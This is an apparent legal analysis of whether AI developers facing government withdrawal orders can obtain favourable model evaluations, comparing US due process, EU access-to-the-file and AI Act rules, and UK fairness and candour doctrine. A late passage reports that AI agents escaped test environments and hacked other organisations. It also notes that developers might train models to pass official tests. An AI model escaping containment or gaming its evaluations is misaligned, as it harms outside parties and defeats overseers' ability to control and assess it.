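Anthropic's win in San Francisco depended on its exclusion from federal work, and Judge Lin did not rule on the company's separate claim to a property interest. An order that stops a developer from selling a model to the public raises a different question, which courts have not yet decided.

Lost sales alone would probably not count as lost property. In College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid (1999), the Supreme Court said that a company's assets are property but the activity of doing business is not. A developer's existing customer contracts and its ownership of the model are better bases for a claim. Ralls supports such a claim, since the judges protected a completed purchase even though the government had the power to undo it.

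A developer's due process claim is weaker for an unreleased model. If Congress required a licence and gave officials broad discretion to refuse it, the developer would be in much the same position as the teacher in *Roth*. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call due process concerns about such an approval system "negligible", but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Their assessment fits a system in which developers need permission from the start, but fits poorly with an order that withdraws a model already on sale.

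If the order is an export control, the government can also argue that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, as courts have said since the early twentieth century. But Lutnick's June letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off its American customers too.

The stigma-plus test may be easier to meet. If officials publicly call a model dangerous and forbid the developer to sell it without a licence, they damage the developer's reputation and remove a legal right that its competitors still have, much as the police chief did in Constantineau. But an is-informed letter is private, and the Supreme Court held in Bishop v. Wood (1976) that reasons given to a person in private do not create a stigma. The developer would need to point to public statements by officials, as Anthropic could have done in June.

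An order that publicly withdraws a model from paying customers therefore probably deprives the developer of a protected interest, but a request to delay an unreleased model under a voluntary framework probably does not.

### The argument from Brady

John Brady, the defendant in Brady v. Maryland (1963), was tried for a murder committed during a robbery. He admitted taking part but said that his companion, Charles Boblit, had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements, and the prosecutor showed him several but held back one in which Boblit confessed to the killing. Brady was sentenced to death. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by withholding favourable evidence that matters to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in bad faith.

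A developer could build on this as follows:

1. An order withdrawing a model takes a protected interest, so due process applies.
2. Due process requires extra procedure where it would prevent serious mistakes at a reasonable cost.
3. An official who uses one evaluation and leaves out others can give a false picture, even if the one used is accurate.
4. The developer can't correct the picture, because only the government has the other evaluations.
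5. Brady shows that withholding favourable evidence can itself violate due process.
6. The agency must therefore disclose favourable evaluations that it does not use.

The claim that selection misleads is generally sound, as the earlier calculation showed, but it is weaker when the testers saw the dangerous ability directly.

The claim that the developer cannot correct the record is weaker. Brady could not have obtained Boblit's confession himself, but a developer has the model and can test it again. The developer's best reply is that officials can dismiss its tests as self-interested more easily than they can dismiss tests they commissioned. The developer may also lack the government's classified tasks.

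Relying on Brady is the hardest step, because courts have generally kept the duty within criminal cases. In 1985 the Fourth Circuit refused to apply it to a labour board case against an employer. A criminal defendant can lose liberty or life, and the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so one withheld document can easily change the verdict. Prosecutors also have a special duty to see that justice is done, and criminal defendants have far fewer ways to demand documents before trial than parties to a civil case.

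This last reason doesn't apply well to a developer, since judges reviewing an agency's decision rarely allow discovery. Courts have also made exceptions. In Demjanjuk v. Petrovsky (1993), the Sixth Circuit applied Brady to civil proceedings in which the government had taken away a man's citizenship and extradited him as a Nazi camp guard. Government lawyers had held back statements suggesting that the guard was somebody else. In 2008 the federal trial court in Washington ordered the government to disclose evidence that undermined its reasons for holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. But these cases involved imprisonment and accusations of terrible crimes, which are far more serious than a company's lost revenue. Some agencies have adopted a similar duty in their own rules, so a developer's rights may depend on which agency it faces.

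The due process cases on evidence, from Greene to Hesai, also describe the duty in terms of what the government uses or relies on. The 2010 case that followed NCRI could support a broader duty. The judges there objected that the group could not rebut the unclassified part of "the record the Secretary was compiling", and a record can include documents that the official considered but did not cite. But neither that case nor Hesai depended on a favourable report that the agency had left aside, so this wording is weak support for a new right.

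Report B is the developer's best case because it covers the safeguards on which the order depends and was in the official's folder, so the agency would not have to search for it. The developer would still have to meet Brady's standard of importance, which the Supreme Court later defined as a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. An official who believes that attackers will get around any safeguard might have signed the order anyway. The developer could probably get Report B without Brady by suing under the APA, where it would be part of the administrative record. The constitutional argument would matter most in export control cases, because Congress has removed that route, and in cases where the developer needs the report before the order takes effect.

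For Report C, the developer would rely on Kyles v. Whitley (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must find out about favourable evidence known to others working for the government on the case, including the police. That would answer the agency's excuse that the official never saw the report. But police officers investigate for the prosecutor, while the testing office in the example was doing separate work and may not have known that an order was coming. If the agency had asked the office to test the model because it was considering a restriction, the office's role would be much closer to that of the police.

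The developer also doesn't know whether Report C is favourable, and Brady doesn't give anyone a right to search the government's files to find out. In Pennsylvania v. Ritchie (1987), a man accused of abusing his daughter wanted a child protection agency's confidential file. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge, not the man's lawyer, to read the file and release anything important. A judge could handle Report C the same way, including the classified parts.

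A developer might do better to ask only for a list of the evaluations of its model that the government commissioned, showing whether each was favourable. As the earlier calculation showed, even the number of tests affects how much a single positive result should worry a reader. An agency could usually provide this list easily, although it might object that even the existence of a test is secret. Hesai does not require a list, but judges could order one under Mathews without deciding whether Brady applies to agencies.

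## Access to the file in European Union law

European Union law often requires more disclosure than the US Constitution, which requires officials to disclose the evidence they use against a company. In the EU, a company that faces a fine can usually inspect the whole case file, including documents that help its defence but that the authority never cited. This right, called "access to the file", would probably give a developer Report B before the authority decides, whereas under the US record rule the developer would have to sue first. But the EU's procedural rules for AI models, adopted in July 2026, grant the right only when a developer faces a fine, so a developer told to withdraw a model may have to argue for access.

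### The right and its origin in competition cases

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking a measure that would harm them, let them see their own file and give reasons for the decision. The right to see the file is subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. Companies have these rights too, and the text doesn't limit the rights to EU companies.

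Judges had already worked out most of the details of access to the file in competition law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates suspected cartels, brings the charges and sets the fine, so it holds nearly all the evidence. It sends each company a "statement of objections" setting out the charges, and the company can then inspect the file and reply.

The Commission fined Hercules, a chemical company, and several other producers for fixing the price of polypropylene, a plastic. Hercules complained that it had not seen the other producers' replies to the charges. In 1991 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the Commission must make available to the companies involved every document it obtained in an investigation, "whether in their favour or otherwise". The exceptions were other companies' business secrets, the Commission's internal documents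 and other confidential information. Hercules still lost, because it had read the replies during the court case and found nothing that would have helped it. On appeal in 1999, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company need only show that it could have used the missing documents in its defence, not that they would have changed the decision.

The Commission accused the Belgian company Solvay and its British rival ICI of agreeing to stay out of each other's markets for soda ash, a raw material for glass, and decided for itself which documents Solvay needed. In 1995 the General Court annulled the Commission's decision against Solvay because the Commission can't decide alone which documents are useful to the defence. The court added that where a case depends on complex economic assessments, the company's advisers must be able to examine the documents that may be relevant.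 The same reasoning fits AI evaluations, where a developer's engineers may recognise the importance of a token limit or a misconfigured router that an official would overlook.

In related soda ash cases, the Commission adopted new decisions against Solvay in 2000 without letting it see the file, and later admitted that it had lost several of the file's binders. The Court of Justice annulled those decisions in 2011. Nobody could say whether the missing binders would have helped Solvay, and the judges resolved the doubt in Solvay's favour.

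Aalborg Portland, a 2004 ruling on a cement cartel, is the leading case on when a failure to disclose leads to annulment. If the authority withheld a document that it used against the company, the judges disregard that document and ask whether the remaining evidence still proves the charge. If it withheld a document that helps the company, the company must show that it could have used the document to contradict the authority's findings and influence the decision, even if only the size of the fine. This test is easier to meet than the one in Brady, which requires a reasonable probability of a different result.

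The right also covers methods. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT, partly because of a statistical model of how the merger would affect prices. The Commission had changed the model after last discussing it with UPS and never sent UPS the final version. In 2019, after FedEx had bought TNT, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the decision. An authority that changed its scoring method after showing Report A to the developer would also risk having its decision annulled.

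### Whether a contractor's report is an internal document

The exception for internal documents could defeat the right of access to the file if it covered every report an authority pays for. The Commission explained the exception for competition cases in a notice published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2005). *Kroes maakt procedure antitrustzaken transparanter*, the Commission's announcement of the notice, describes the file as all documents that are part of the procedure behind the statement of objections. It lists only two categories as closed to access: internal documents, and business secrets or other confidential information.

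Internal documents are mainly drafts, memos and opinions by Commission staff. The notice's reason for keeping them closed is that they are not evidence, so they can neither incriminate nor clear a company. According to JD Supra, the internal documents in a public-access case about a cartel file included notes on the conclusions to draw from the evidence, correspondence with other competition authorities and consultations with other Commission departments.

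The notice treats a contractor's test results as evidence. A company can see the results of a study that the Commission ordered for the proceedings, together with the study's terms of reference and methodology. It cannot see the Commission's correspondence with the contractor about the quality or cost of the work. Under these rules, the developer would get Report B and the instructions given to the contractor, but not an email in which an official complained that the contractor had barely tried to get around the safeguards.

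A favourable test by the authority's own staff is harder to classify. The authority could call it an internal document because its employees wrote it. The developer could reply that transcripts of a model's behaviour are evidence, whoever collected them. The developer's argument seems better, because internal documents are withheld on the ground that they prove nothing. The developer would have a stronger claim to the transcripts and scores than to the testers' opinion of them.

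### Careful examination and secret evidence

Access to the file doesn't help a developer obtain a report that was never placed there. In competition cases, the General Court has held that the Commission need not volunteer documents from outside the investigation file that it doesn't intend to use. In *Atlantic Container Line* (2003), the court explained that a company that learns of such a document must expressly ask for it. A developer could still ask the authority whether any other office had tested the model.

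The authority may also have to look at Report C itself, under a separate duty: an authority with wide discretion must examine "carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects of a case. The Court of Justice stated this duty in 1991, in a dispute over an electron microscope that the Technische Universität München had imported from Japan. The university wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. A group of experts advised the Commission that one did, and the Commission refused the exemption. The Court declared the refusal invalid because there was no evidence that the experts knew the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope, and because the university had no chance to explain its needs to them.

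A developer could argue that an authority that never asked its own testing office for results has not done this. As with the similar American argument, the developer might win on this point and still not get a copy of Report C.

The Court of Justice addressed the further difficulty of classified evidence in 2013, in a case known as Kadi II. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as linked to al-Qaeda. After he won a first case in 2008, the Commission sent him the committee's summary of its reasons, invited his comments and kept his assets frozen. The Court ruled for him again because no evidence supported the allegations he had denied.

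The judges held that an authority can sometimes withhold evidence from a person for security reasons, but it can't refuse to show that evidence to the court, which decides whether the secrecy is justified. If the secrecy isn't justified and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the court ignores that evidence. If the secrecy is justified, the court looks for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and considers how far the person's inability to reply weakens the evidence. The General Court has since adopted a procedure for reading such material without showing it to the other side.

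These rules apply to secret evidence that an authority uses, so they would protect a developer if the order relied on the classified part of Report C, but would help less if nobody relied on it. The Court also held that the authority must examine a person's answer to the allegations and consider whether to ask the UN committee for more information, including confidential information. By analogy, a developer that raised the possibility of other tests could expect the authority to ask the testing office about them.

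### How the AI Act handles evaluations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm.

The AI Office normally first asks the developer for documents and information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may then test the model if the information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. Before testing, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

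Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's use of the model. This protects the tests from a developer that might train its model to pass them. It also leaves the developer with no record of how many attempts the testers made or how they made them, so the developer must rely on the file for that information.

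When the Commission chooses an expert, it must check for shared ownership, staff or resources and for contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It can choose from a standing list, hold a tender, or directly appoint a member of the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Developers may object that an expert lacks the required skills or independence. They can use this right only if they know who the expert is, so a developer in the EU would probably learn that somebody was writing Report B, even though the regulation does not expressly require that it be told.

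Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can respond to an evaluation by requesting that the developer comply with the Act, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only requests to reduce a risk require that the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A request to withdraw the model, a more drastic measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that withdrawal must require at least as much evidence as risk reduction.

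Although the measure is called a request, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

### What the rules provide on the file

The developer's rights depend on whether the Commission is planning a fine. If it is, the implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The developer also gets access to the file on request, but this "shall not be granted before the notification of the preliminary findings".

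The developer receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. The Commission must also give outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer "all documents on its file, without any redactions", under strict terms. These advisers can't be the developer's employees or pass on what they read. They have one week to ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version of a document to the developer, and the Commission will agree only if the document is indispensable to the defence.

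This arrangement works well for price lists and contracts, but less well for AI evaluations. The engineers who built a model are the best able to spot a faulty test of it, and they work for the developer. An outside expert may notice that a test used an outdated version of the model, but may not know that the version had a particular bug.

In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold a document even from the outside experts, if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. It can provide redacted documents instead of full ones to avoid disproportionate delay. Article 8(5) of the regulation also excludes confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities. The Commission may nonetheless disclose and use whatever it needs "to prove an infringement". The regulation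 has no matching provision for material that would disprove one, so a developer seeking such material would have to rely on the Charter and the competition cases.

The rules for a withdrawal are much more limited. The AI Act takes them from an older product safety law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. That law's article, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires the authority to state the "exact grounds" of its measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give the company at least 10 working days to respond, but it includes no right to see the file.

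| | Fine (Article 101) | Withdrawal or other measure (Article 93) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | Preliminary findings and the documents they mention | The exact grounds |
| Time to reply | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Access to the rest of the file | Yes, mostly through outside advisers | Not provided for |
| What a court can do | Cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Annul the measure |

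Under these rules, a developer that refuses to withdraw its model could face a fine and would then see the file, but a developer that withdraws it would have no right to see the file. Taking a leading model off the European market might nonetheless cost more than the fine.

The developer can fall back on Article 41 of the Charter, which applies to any individual measure that harms it. The Court of Justice has recognised a broad right to the file outside competition law. In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), Hungarian tax officials refused a company's tax deductions because of what they found when investigating its suppliers. The Court held that the company must be able to see the evidence behind the decision and other documents useful to its defence, especially those that helped its case, unless the public interest justified a restriction. The Commission can reply that the General Court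 has refused to apply the competition rules by analogy to anti-fraud investigations and reviews of state subsidies. The developer has the better argument, since the Charter covers withdrawals and the regulation's recitals cite it, but judges might allow less than full access if officials had to act quickly.

If the Commission makes a preliminary finding that a developer broke the Act, it can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. This power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Article 92 or 93, so a developer could argue that the Commission can't give itself a new power through procedural rules.

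### Reports A, B and C in an EU case

If the Commission plans to fine a developer and cites a report by the AI Office's testers in its preliminary findings, the developer gets a copy with the confidential parts blacked out. The Commission can't withhold the report by calling it internal, because it has used the report as evidence. If the test transcripts are separate documents, only the developer's outside advisers may see them in full.

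Report B should also be on the file, since the Commission appointed the expert to evaluate this model. The Commission might argue that the report is its own internal document because the expert tested the model "on its behalf". That would conflict with its practice in competition cases and with the requirement that the expert be independent, although this means independent of AI companies. Its argument would be somewhat stronger if the expert sat on the scientific panel, because Article 8(5) excludes the panel's internal documents. But the Commission appoints panel members as individuals to test models, and their reports are separate from the panel's deliberations.

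If the Commission wrongly withheld Report B, the developer would have a good case for annulment under Aalborg Portland. Report B contradicts the claim that the safeguards are inadequate, and the developer could have used it to argue against a fine, or at least for a smaller one. To show this, the developer might first need the judges to order the Commission to produce the report.

Report C is probably out of reach, as it is in the United States. It never became part of the file, and several exceptions would cover any part that the security agency contributed. Article 78 of the Act also requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, national security and classified information, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* repeats these aims. Under the same article, authorities must delete data once they no longer need it, and the implementing regulation extends this duty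 to outside experts. If officials deleted test logs before a developer could contest a fine, they could be unable to show that the missing material was harmless, like the Commission in the Solvay case.

If the developer knew enough about Report C to ask for it, the duty of careful examination would give the Commission a reason to request the report. This would be easier if the testing office were one of the Commission's own departments. The Commission has no power over a British or American institute.

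### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The implementing regulation governing that power took effect on 10 August. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the Act. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, it moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

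Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A separate regulation will cover proceedings over AI systems, such as chatbots. It was still a draft when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

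The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Some of the requests asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations, so the Commission could have acquired favourable reports that developers had paid for themselves.

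Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Over the summer, the companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The right to the file begins only when the Commission issues preliminary findings, so the new rules on access had not yet been properly tested.

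According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, so much of the testing is likely to go to outsiders. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, for technical help with AI safety. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; hacking; harmful manipulation; and wider social risks. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

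These contracts pay for risk models, tests and monitoring tools, which the AI Office can use on many models. A contractor that tries out a new hacking test on ten models may write a report on all of them long before the Commission investigates any of their developers. The Commission could say that the report belongs to a research project and not to the case file. Like the company in Atlantic Container Line, the developer would then have to know about the report before it could ask for it.

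The AI Office is also considering tests by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies for long periods with the same access as employees. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for a workshop in January 2027, the Office asked experts what these evaluators should be free to publish, when a developer may delay or redact a report, and whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions.

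### Public access to documents

Anyone without a case against them, such as a journalist or a competitor, has to use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to the US Freedom of Information Act. According to the European Commission's guidance for its trade staff, the regulation covers all documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others, so a contractor's report qualifies. People and companies outside the EU can also request documents, according to the same guidance.

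The exceptions are wide. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security, and it will normally refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against the energy company EnBW, which had requested documents from a cartel file, and accepted a general presumption that releasing such documents would cause such harm to commercial interests and investigations. If judges apply the same presumption to AI investigations, the Commission could refuse a request for Reports A and B without giving separate reasons for each.

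Public access may be more useful for finding out who advised the authority. In a 2015 Court of Justice case, the environmental group ClientEarth and a pesticide campaign group had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for outside experts' comments on draft pesticide guidance. EFSA released the comments without saying which expert had made which. The Court held that the groups had shown a need for the names, because critics had accused EFSA of choosing experts with ties to industry and the public could not check this without the names. Someone seeking the names of an AI model's testers could make the same argument, although the authority might answer that naming them would expose them to pressure or hackers.

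## Fair consultation and candour in United Kingdom law

British courts ask whether a public body treated the affected party fairly, which usually includes telling that party enough about the case against it to respond. They have not recognised a general right to inspect the body's whole file, and the EU Charter no longer applies in the United Kingdom. The duty to act fairly comes from judge-made common law and can apply even if the relevant statute does not mention it. In LTV, the US Supreme Court refused to let judges add procedures in this way.

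According to its official page, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office and exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that no legislation created the institute and that it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. Fairness therefore becomes a question only when a minister or regulator uses a legal power because of the institute's findings.

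Parliament has not created such a power for frontier models. Rost notes that no frontier AI bill had passed by early 2026. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. For now, a minister who wanted a model withdrawn would have to rely on a general law, such as the power to make safety regulations for consumer goods, and would first have to show that the law covers AI models.

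### A ban based on advice the company had not seen

A health minister used that consumer safety power in the 1980s against United States Tobacco, which made Skoal Bandits, sachets of tobacco that users hold between the cheek and gum. The government had encouraged the company to build a factory near Glasgow, which opened in 1985 with help from a public grant. Officials already knew of a health risk, because a committee of independent scientists had advised in 1984 that this kind of tobacco caused mouth cancer. The company agreed not to sell it to anyone under 18.

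In June 1986 the committee went further and recommended a ban. The government proposed one in February 1988 but did not tell the company about the committee's recommendation until October, after the company had sent in its objections. The minister then refused to disclose the text of the advice, saying that the company already knew the gist, although it knew only the conclusion.

Two judges of the Divisional Court quashed the ban in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health, Ex parte United States Tobacco* (1990, reported 1992). Lord Justice Taylor found that no significant new evidence had emerged between 1984 and 1986. The scientists had changed their assessment of the existing evidence, so the company needed to know their reasons to reply. He expected a high degree of candour because the government had led the company on, the ban affected almost nobody else, and it was likely to be catastrophic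 for the company's British business. The government argued that experts might speak less freely if companies could identify them. Taylor was unconvinced and added that officials could have blacked out the names.

The company lost its other arguments. The judges thought it rational to ban a new habit while leaving cigarettes legal, and they held that past encouragement could not stop a minister from changing policy. They also refused the company a right to read the roughly 300 responses from other people. The government banned the product again in 1992, this time to implement an EU directive.

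AI evaluators can also draw different conclusions from the same results. A developer that learned only that a committee now considered its model dangerous would find it as hard to reply as United States Tobacco did.

### Measures aimed at one company

In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order took effect immediately, without warning to the bank. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order.

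The majority held that a person whom a measure specifically targets should have this opportunity unless the statute excludes it, or unless consultation would be impractical or defeat the purpose of the measure. The Treasury could not rely on these exceptions, because the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it, and the Treasury could have disclosed earlier the material it later had to disclose in court. The bank's right to sue afterwards was no substitute, because the damage began at once. The dissenting judges thought that Parliament had laid down a complete procedure and that courts should not rewrite it.

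In the lead judgment, Lord Sumption relied on a passage by Lord Mustill in Doody, a 1993 case about prisoners serving life sentences. Lord Mustill reasoned, in words quoted by RFB Legal, that people usually cannot make "worthwhile representations" without knowing what may weigh against them, so fairness will very often require the authority to tell them the "gist of the case".

The bank also won, by five votes to four, on the ground that the Treasury had not justified singling it out when comparable banks posed the same risk. A developer could make a similar argument if rival models on the market had done as well on the same test.

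British and American law differ most over orders against a single company. Under the APA, the company has no general right to see the evidence before the agency acts. British judges expect more openness when a measure falls mainly on one party, even if the minister issues it as general regulations. However, a minister who learned that attackers were already using a model could probably argue that there was no time to consult.

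### Internal advice

The working test in these cases is whether the affected party had enough information to make a worthwhile response. The High Court stated it more precisely in Edwards v Environment Agency, a dispute over a cement works. According to Estates Gazette, objectors need enough information to challenge any facts and arguments that the decision-maker could see as likely to influence the decision.

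The test does not usually cover advice from the decision-maker's own staff. In Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment (1980), officials had revised their methods of forecasting traffic after a public inquiry into two stretches of motorway. Objectors wanted the minister to reopen the inquiry, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that he did not have to, because ministers can draw on their department's expertise without showing each piece of advice to objectors. In the tobacco case, Taylor distinguished the committee's advice from the confidential advice that civil servants give ministers on administrative and political questions.

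Edwards concerned scientific work by an agency's own staff. The owner of a cement works in Rugby had applied for a permit that would also let it burn shredded tyres as fuel. Its consultants had modelled the fine dust from the main chimney and, according to the House of Lords' *R (on the application of Edwards and another (Appellant)) v Environment Agency* (2008), predicted that the chimney would add at most 0.17 micrograms per cubic metre to air that already contained 36 to 40, against a legal limit of 50.

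The Environment Agency asked its in-house modelling unit to check this work. The unit included dust escaping from other parts of the plant and found that, on certain assumptions, dust levels were likely to exceed the limit locally. The agency thought those assumptions unrealistic. It granted the permit in August 2003 without showing the public the unit's two reports.

A resident, David Edwards, challenged the permit. In *Edwards & Anor v The Environment Agency & Ors*, the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court that withholding the reports had been unfair, even though the agency's own staff had produced them. The unit had gone beyond checking the company's figures and raised a highly technical subject that the public might otherwise never have examined, and the agency had then distanced itself from the unit's predictions. The judges said that fairness may require disclosure when a decision-maker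 receives potentially significant internal material during the process.

Edwards still lost, because the courts refused to quash the permit. By the time the House of Lords ruled in 2008, measurements had replaced the predictions. According to Landmark Chambers' *House of Lords dismisses appeal in R Edwards v Environment Agency*, Lord Hoffmann said that events had "completely overtaken" the reports' relevance. The finding of unfairness therefore comes from the lower courts.

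AI evaluations go out of date much faster than air quality forecasts, so if a developer waits years for a ruling, the model evaluated may no longer matter. Since 2015, a statute has also required judges to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake, except in cases of exceptional public interest. This is less favourable to challengers than the approach in Hesai, where the American judges would not assume that a reply would have made no difference.

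### Whether a developer could demand test code and transcripts

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, restricted a group of Alzheimer's drugs, including one made by Eisai, to patients with moderately severe disease. It relied on a computer model that compared the drugs' costs with their benefits. NICE gave companies a read-only copy of the model, so they could see the formulas and data but could not change an assumption and run it again. Eisai went to court to get a working copy.

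According to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, NICE argued that it was responsible for checking the model, that the university that developed the model held the rights, that releasing it would add two to three months, and that no other company had asked for it. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai. The model was central to NICE's decision, the government had commissioned and paid for it, and companies had already received a read-only copy under confidentiality undertakings. Lord Justice Richards wrote that judges should be "very slow" to let administrative burdens outweigh fairness, as quoted in Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*.

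The judges left the guidance in place. They ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had consulted and allow them 42 days to comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. After the House of Lords refused to hear an appeal, NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

A developer would want test code for the same reason. It could rerun the test with a lower token limit, or correct a mistake like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, and see whether the result changed. UK AISI has released its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software, so the developer might need little more than the tasks, the settings and any private changes to the code.

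The government would have better objections to disclosure than NICE had. A hacking test can contain working attack methods, and a developer could train its next model on the tasks. A developer that knows the settings can also run its own tests on its model. *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health* may not be a strong precedent outside drug appraisal. Lord Justice Richards stressed in that case that fairness does not require disclosure of material merely because it is significant, and that NICE's process called for an exceptional degree of openness. In 2009 the Court of Appeal distinguished the case when easyJet complained about a consultation on airport charges at Gatwick.

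A developer would find transcripts easier to obtain than code, because the transcripts are the evidence for the result. A judge who followed Eisai would probably require disclosure of the transcripts and settings under confidentiality terms. To get the full code, the developer would do best to identify a specific problem that it could not investigate without it.

A contract with an outside tester could also prevent disclosure. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute*, a 2009 case brought by another drug company, NICE said it wanted to disclose its economic model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of the essential data. A government that bought an evaluation built on secret questions could make the same argument. It can avoid this problem by insisting on the right to show the developer the results and methods when it commissions the work.

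### The duty of candour

A developer that learns of a report too late to answer it can ask for judicial review. Parties to ordinary civil lawsuits in England usually have to disclose relevant documents, but in judicial review they do so only if the judge orders it. The public body instead owes the court a duty of candour, which means it must give a full and frank account of the facts and its reasons, even if this harms its case.

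Birketts' *Rethinking duty of candour under the Hillsborough Law* explains that the duty of candour exists because public bodies hold much of the evidence. Public Law Project's *The Hillsborough Law* cites the 1986 case Huddleston for the idea that judicial review is a partnership between the court and the public body. In a well-known phrase, public bodies should play "with all cards face upwards on the table".

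In 2018 the Court of Appeal found that the Home Office had seriously breached the duty of candour in a case about unaccompanied children at the Calais migrant camp. Officials had given the children only brief reasons for refusal, partly because they feared legal challenges, and the Home Office's evidence did not disclose this fear. The charity that sued learned of it from emails that came out in other proceedings.

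Judges can also order a public body to produce a document. The leading case is Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland (2006). The Commission, which regulates marches, had restricted an Orange Order parade in Dunloy, a mainly Catholic village. David Tweed, a member of the local lodge, argued that the restrictions violated his rights to freedom of religion, expression and assembly. The Commission summarised the police reports and other material it had used but would not hand over the documents.

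Under the older approach, Tweed would have needed some reason to think that the summary was inaccurate. The House of Lords held that the question was instead whether disclosure was necessary to resolve the case fairly and justly. Lord Bingham added that a public authority should ordinarily produce any document significant to its decision, because even a careful summary can distort the original. The judges wanted the trial judge to read the documents first and decide which, if any, Tweed should see.

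This approach would help a developer, since a summary of an evaluation can easily leave out the token limit or the number of attempts. It would help most where the judge has to decide whether a restriction was proportionate, as in Tweed, because that requires a closer look at the evidence. Judges still expect to order disclosure only occasionally. But a developer seeking it does not have to show bad faith or overcome the American presumption that the agency has compiled its record properly.

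### The Hillsborough Law

The government's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would put a duty of candour into statute. It is popularly called the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 disaster at Hillsborough football stadium, in which 97 Liverpool fans died and after which the police covered up their own mistakes. AP (2026) reported that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously in July. In October it was at second reading, an early stage, in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*.

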